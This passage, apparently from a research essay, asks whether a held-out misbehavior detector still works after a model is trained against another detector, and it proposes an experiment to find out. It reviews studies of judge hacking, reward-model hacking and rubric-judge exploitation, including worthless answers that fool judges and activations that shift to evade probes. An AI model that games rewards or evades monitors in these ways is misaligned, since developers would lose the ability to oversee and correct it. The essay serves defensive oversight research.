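The simplest prediction is that accurate detectors are harder to fool. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang tested this by training two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school math problems. The only reward came from a frozen language model that judged whether each solution was correct, given the problem but not the reference answer. Wang used eight judges, in 12 pairings of model and judge.

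Wang measured how deeply training fooled a judge with

fooled fraction = (share of wrong answers accepted late in training − share accepted before) / (1 − share accepted before).

For example, the largest Qwen judge accepted 16% of the smaller model's wrong answers before training and 47% late in training, which gives a fooled fraction of about 0.37. Across the 12 pairs, a judge's initial AUROC had a Spearman correlation of −0.69 with its fooled fraction (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). These are the seven judges that Wang paired with the smaller model:

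| Judge | AUROC before training | Fooled fraction late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.98 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 0.37 |

The trend is clear but noisy. For example, the Llama 8B and Qwen 3B judges started with almost the same AUROC, but one was fooled noticeably more than the other after training. The interval is also too narrow, because it treats the 12 pairs as independent even though they share judges and models.

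Wang also looked for a better predictor than AUROC, comparing eight candidate measures with three simpler baselines on the first eight pairs. The calibration slope, which is how steeply the chance that an answer is correct rises with the judge's raw score, did best. Its absolute correlation with the fooled fraction was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for AUROC. Wang then fixed the predictor and its fitted line, recorded a cryptographic hash of the file so that nobody could change it unnoticed, and trained against three new judges.

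AUROC ranked all three new judges correctly. The calibration slope got one of the three comparisons wrong, and its average error in predicting the fooled fraction was 0.19, about twice AUROC's. The slope seems to have mostly measured the numerical scale a judge uses for its scores, which differs between model families. The test is inconclusive, since even a random predictor orders three judges correctly one time in six. Still, the slope looked nearly perfect on eight cases and then did no better than AUROC on new ones, and the same is likely to happen to anyone who screens predictors for detector B.

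All of these predictors concern the judge that the model trained against, so they might help a developer choose detector A. They don't show whether detector B will survive, and an accurate B could still fail if the model's new cheats happen to fool it.

Other studies give less support for accuracy as a predictor, even for the judge used in training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* tested judges that could see the reference answer, and recorded when a model began to exploit them with worthless answers such as a single opening bracket. One judge, which other researchers had fine-tuned to check answers, was more accurate than the original model (0.979 against 0.933). On hard problems, however, the fine-tuned judge was exploited in all three runs, and the original in one of three. Wong and colleagues found that four judges with similar accuracy before training lost different amounts of it when used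 in the reward. Those built on generally more capable models lost less, though four judges are too few to be sure of that.

The type of error may explain part of this disagreement. The wrong answers that fooled Wang's judges were fairly ordinary. Of the 220 that Wang and an AI assistant read, 127 followed a wrong plan and 54 contained an arithmetic slip. Accuracy on typical answers measures how well a judge spots such mistakes, but has little to do with how it handles a lone bracket. If the same holds for misbehavior detectors, B's accuracy on known cheats will be a much better guide when the trained model cheats in familiar ways than when it finds a new way to cheat.

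These results also need caution when applied to misbehavior detectors because Wang's models had little chance to earn more reward honestly. Even when Wang rewarded the smaller model for truly correct answers, its accuracy didn't detectably improve. A misbehavior detector is usually used alongside a task reward that the model can earn through honest work, so studies of answer judges probably exaggerate how often a model will turn to evasion. They are likely better evidence about what happens once it does.

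### Errors found against one judge and tried on another

One part of Wang's study involves a judge with no role in the reward. Wang showed the Llama 3B judge wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. On answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge, the Llama judge's fooled fraction was 0.05 for the smaller model and −0.18 for the larger one. The negative value means that the Llama judge accepted these answers less often than wrong answers in general. On answers that had fooled the two stronger Qwen judges, its fooled fraction ranged from 0.07 to 0.36, although some of the answers behind the higher values were actually correct.

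The second judge was the same throughout, so the choice of second judge can't explain why some sets of errors transferred and others didn't. The strength of the first judge probably matters, as it did in Aether Research's spillover results. Wang did not measure how much the judges' errors overlapped before training, so these results can't show whether overlap would have predicted the transfer. Some of the transfer may also have existed from the start, because a wrong answer that fools one judge is often hard for others too.

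*Which Loopholes Get Found?* is the strongest evidence that a developer can find such errors before training. The researchers ranked tricks by exposure, which combines how often the model uses a trick with how often the judge accepts it, and recorded before training which trick they expected the model to exploit first. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the trick with the highest exposure came first. The trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of these runs, and the trick that the model used most often came first in two. In six further runs, the researchers chose pairs of tricks for which exposure disagreed with one of its two factors, and exposure predicted the first exploit correctly in all six. Ranking by the judge's accuracy did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.379.

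This is also about the judge used in training, but it suggests a better way to use the conditional detection probability. That probability weights B's catch rate on each trick by the trick's exposure, whereas training tends to settle on a single trick.

Suppose A misses 100 known cheats, of which 40 use the same trick and 60 use various rarer ones. One candidate for B catches only the 60 rare ones, so its conditional detection probability is 60%. A second candidate catches only the other 40, so its probability is 40%. If the model ends up using only the common trick during training, the second candidate will catch all of its cheats and the first will catch none. B's catch rate on the trick with the highest exposure might therefore predict survival better than its overall rate, but nobody has tried this.

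Even then, the developer would need to look beyond the first trick. In six runs, a later trick became more common after the first one did, and each time the judge accepted the later trick more often. The developer should therefore also test B on the tricks that A misses most reliably, even if the model rarely uses them yet.

The important trick may not appear at all before training. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model fell into any of the 14 types of trick the researchers studied. They had to fine-tune the model on examples of the tricks before it used them often enough to learn from the reward. A developer who samples from an ordinary model could easily estimate an exposure of zero for the trick that eventually takes over.

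Collecting cheats from a training run helps, but may not fully solve this problem. Wong and colleagues fitted a probe to cheats from three runs that had no detector in the reward, then used that probe to penalize the model during training. When they repeated the three runs with the data in the same order, the model did not cheat and its activations did not shift to evade the probe. In seven runs with the data in a different order, the probe still suppressed cheating, but the activations shifted about as much as they did against a probe trained on unrelated data. If data order can matter that much, one trial run may not be a good guide to how the next will put pressure on a detector.

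### Reward models with shared pretraining

It is easy to check before training whether two detectors have a common origin, and an older study of reward models suggests that this matters. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for every task and size. On ordinary test data, the 25 were almost equally accurate. At the smallest size, they predicted which of two summaries people preferred with an average accuracy of 65.8% and a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

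The researchers had one reward model choose the best of up to 64 candidate outputs and had the others score its choice. Reward models built from the same pretrained copy as the selecting model overrated the chosen outputs, while those built from a different copy gave them clearly lower scores. Reward models that shared a pretrained copy with the selecting model therefore shared more of its errors, even though their accuracy on ordinary data did not show this. The same gap appeared with larger reward models.

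The researchers also tracked agreement during reinforcement learning, by checking how similarly two reward models ranked five outputs for the same prompt. Agreement fell as training went on, especially when the penalty for drifting from the original model was weak, and it was lower between reward models with different pretraining. For someone holding out a reward model, falling agreement is mostly good news, because it suggests that the held-out model's scores aren't simply following those of the one in training. (Some of the fall could have a duller cause, if the outputs became so alike that there was less to rank.)

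Pretraining the reward models differently did not remove every error they shared. Combining five reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Every reward model in one ensemble gave a high score to a wordy reply that didn't answer the question. Language models trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, while those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. All the reward models for a task had learned from the same labeled data, and changing the random seed can't correct a bias in that data.

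This seems to conflict with the findings on fixed cases, where choosing detectors from different model families barely reduced joint errors. Eisenstein and colleagues compared reward models of nearly equal accuracy on outputs that one of the models had selected. A common origin may matter more on such outputs than on a random sample of cases. If so, overlap measured before training would understate the danger. However, they compared groups of pairs and did not test whether a pair's initial correlation predicted its later agreement. Small fine-tuned reward models may also depend more on chance differences in pretraining than large language models that judge from a prompt.

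### Judges that share a rubric

Two studies from 2026 come closer to the situation of a developer who uses a cheap detector in training and holds out a better one. Both use rubrics, which are lists of criteria an answer should meet. A judge marks which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions. They used either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and held out a panel consisting of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. At regular intervals they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and counted how many the whole panel rejected:

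| Training judge and subject | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Share of new credits that the panel rejected during training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, medical | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| GPT-4o-mini, medical | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |

The training judge's initial error rate correctly ranks the four runs by how many bad credits the panel would find. It does not predict how much the problem would grow, since the medical run with GPT-4o-mini got worse by 26 points and the science run by only 12. Like Wang's predictors, the error rate describes the judge used in training. The panel's own initial accuracy can't explain differences between runs, because the panel was the same in every run.

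The panel caught many errors that the weak judge missed, which is encouraging if a stronger detector B is available. But the count includes only credits that all three panel members rejected, so it omits any wrong credit that even one of them accepted. The researchers acknowledge that the panel may share errors with the training judges. They also ran each setup with only one random seed.

GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, but both made the same types of error in nearly the same proportions, such as crediting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. A stronger detector may therefore catch much more misbehavior than a weaker one while still tending to miss the same kinds.

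The rubric was another source of shared error. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model's answers with those of the model trained against the strong medical judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the same three judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model had learned to write more complete answers, which the rubric rewarded, but they were also longer and less accurate. Using judges from three companies did not correct for what the shared rubric left out. Two misbehavior detectors with the same definition of cheating would presumably have the same problem, and rewording B's prompt might make the detectors more independent than switching its model would.

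Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tracked scores from the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger held-out judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, throughout training. On medical questions, both judges' scores for an 8-billion-parameter model rose for about 240 steps. The held-out judge's score then peaked at 31% and began to fall, while the training judge's kept climbing to 72%. Comparing the two scores only during the early steps would have given no warning of this split. The researchers point out that a constant bias in either judge can't produce such a divergence, although they can't rule out that the held-out judge's errors changed along with the model.

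As a remedy, they left out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that the model couldn't rely on satisfying the same criteria each time. Leaving out about half reduced the gap between the two judges on science questions late in training from 37 points to about 30. The judges and the starting model were the same with and without this change, so any measurement taken on them before training would have been identical, yet the outcomes differed. A predictor therefore needs to include how the developer plans to train, as well as measurements of the two detectors.

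### What an overlap measure would have to beat

There is no comparable evidence for joint miss rates, conditional detection probabilities or score correlations. Jha's selection test gives some reason to doubt that these measurements predict survival, but the evidence is weak because the test concerned panels that average their members' scores.

Wong and colleagues recommend testing detectors for "error de-correlation", by which they mean that a detector's errors don't depend on anything in the output. They built artificial detectors by flipping some of the true labels at random. Detectors with 90% or even 70% accuracy matched or outperformed the real judge and probe, because the model had no pattern to learn. Against the 90% version, cheating earned about 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25, and rewording a cheat could not raise its average. Their recommendation doesn't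 support measuring the error correlation between two detectors, which can be zero even when both have perfectly learnable errors.

So an overlap measure needs to predict survival better than B's own accuracy does. B's accuracy is easy to measure, and evidence from answer judges gives it at least some support as a predictor. It also partly determines the overlap measures, because a very accurate B will have few joint misses with any A. If pairs with few joint misses survive, that may only mean that accurate detectors survive, in which case the developer didn't need the two-by-two table.

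### An experiment that could settle it

A 2026 forum comment outlines the basic experiment. Researchers would choose several methods of detecting misalignment on an auditing benchmark, a set of models with known, deliberately planted misbehavior, and train against one of them. They would then measure how much less the model misbehaves and how much worse the other methods become at detecting the misbehavior that remains. Aether Research ran nearly this experiment but did not compare the results with overlap measured beforehand. Its published run data might allow a rough first comparison with little effort.

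Comparing predictors requires many pairs of detectors. Suppose the experiment uses 12 detectors, including language models with different prompts and probes at different layers. Each can serve as A with any of the other 11 as B, which makes 132 ordered pairs. Far fewer training runs are needed, because one run against A tests all 11 candidates for B. Five runs against each detector, plus five with no detector in the reward, come to 65. Wong and colleagues report 8 to 12 hours on one H200 graphics processor for each run of their 4-billion-parameter model, so at that size the experiment would take roughly 520 to 780 processor-hours.

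Before the first run, the researchers would write down every predictor, how to calculate it, and the false-alarm rate for setting the thresholds. The list would include the six candidates in the table, the coupling slope that the selection model predicts, and B's catch rate on the trick with the highest exposure. Wang's calibration slope shows why they should do this early. With a dozen measures and only a few dozen pairs, some measure will fit well by luck.

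Researchers should also define the outcome in advance, and could reasonably use whether B detects the finished model's cheating at a fixed false-alarm rate. Runs that end in honest models can't show whether B survived, so researchers should report them separately instead of counting them as successes for B. If half of the 60 runs against a detector end that way, only 30 remain to test the predictors. The runs without a detector show how much B would have changed anyway.

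Choosing detectors carefully can keep accuracy from confounding the result. For each A, the pool should contain at least two candidates for B with similar miss rates but different overlap with A. For example, both might miss 10% of all cheats, while the first catches 90% of A's misses and the second only 60%. If the first survives more often across many choices of A, overlap predicts survival independently of accuracy. If both survive equally often, the developer can choose by accuracy alone. Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 reward models, which have nearly identical accuracy but different origins, come close to the required pool.

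The unit of analysis has to be the training run, because the 660 results for B from the 60 runs aren't independent. If one model discovers a trick that fools seven detectors, those seven results reflect a single discovery. If a predictor had a rank correlation of 0.5 with survival, treating all 660 results as independent would give a 95% interval of about 0.44 to 0.56. With 60 independent observations, the interval would be 0.27 to 0.67. With 12, the number of pairs in Wang's study, it would be −0.12 to 0.84, too wide to distinguish the predictor from a useless one. Even 60 somewhat overstates the number of independent observations, because the same detectors appear in many runs.

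Finally, the predictors have to work on detectors that played no part in choosing or fitting them. Testing this requires setting aside whole detectors, because a detector in a randomly chosen test pair would usually also appear in the pairs used for fitting. If the researchers set aside four of the 12 detectors, the other eight form 56 ordered pairs for fitting and the four form 12 for testing. The remaining 64 pairs each contain one detector from each group. Results for these pairs are worth reporting separately, because they apply to a company that has used detector A for years and is considering a new detector B.
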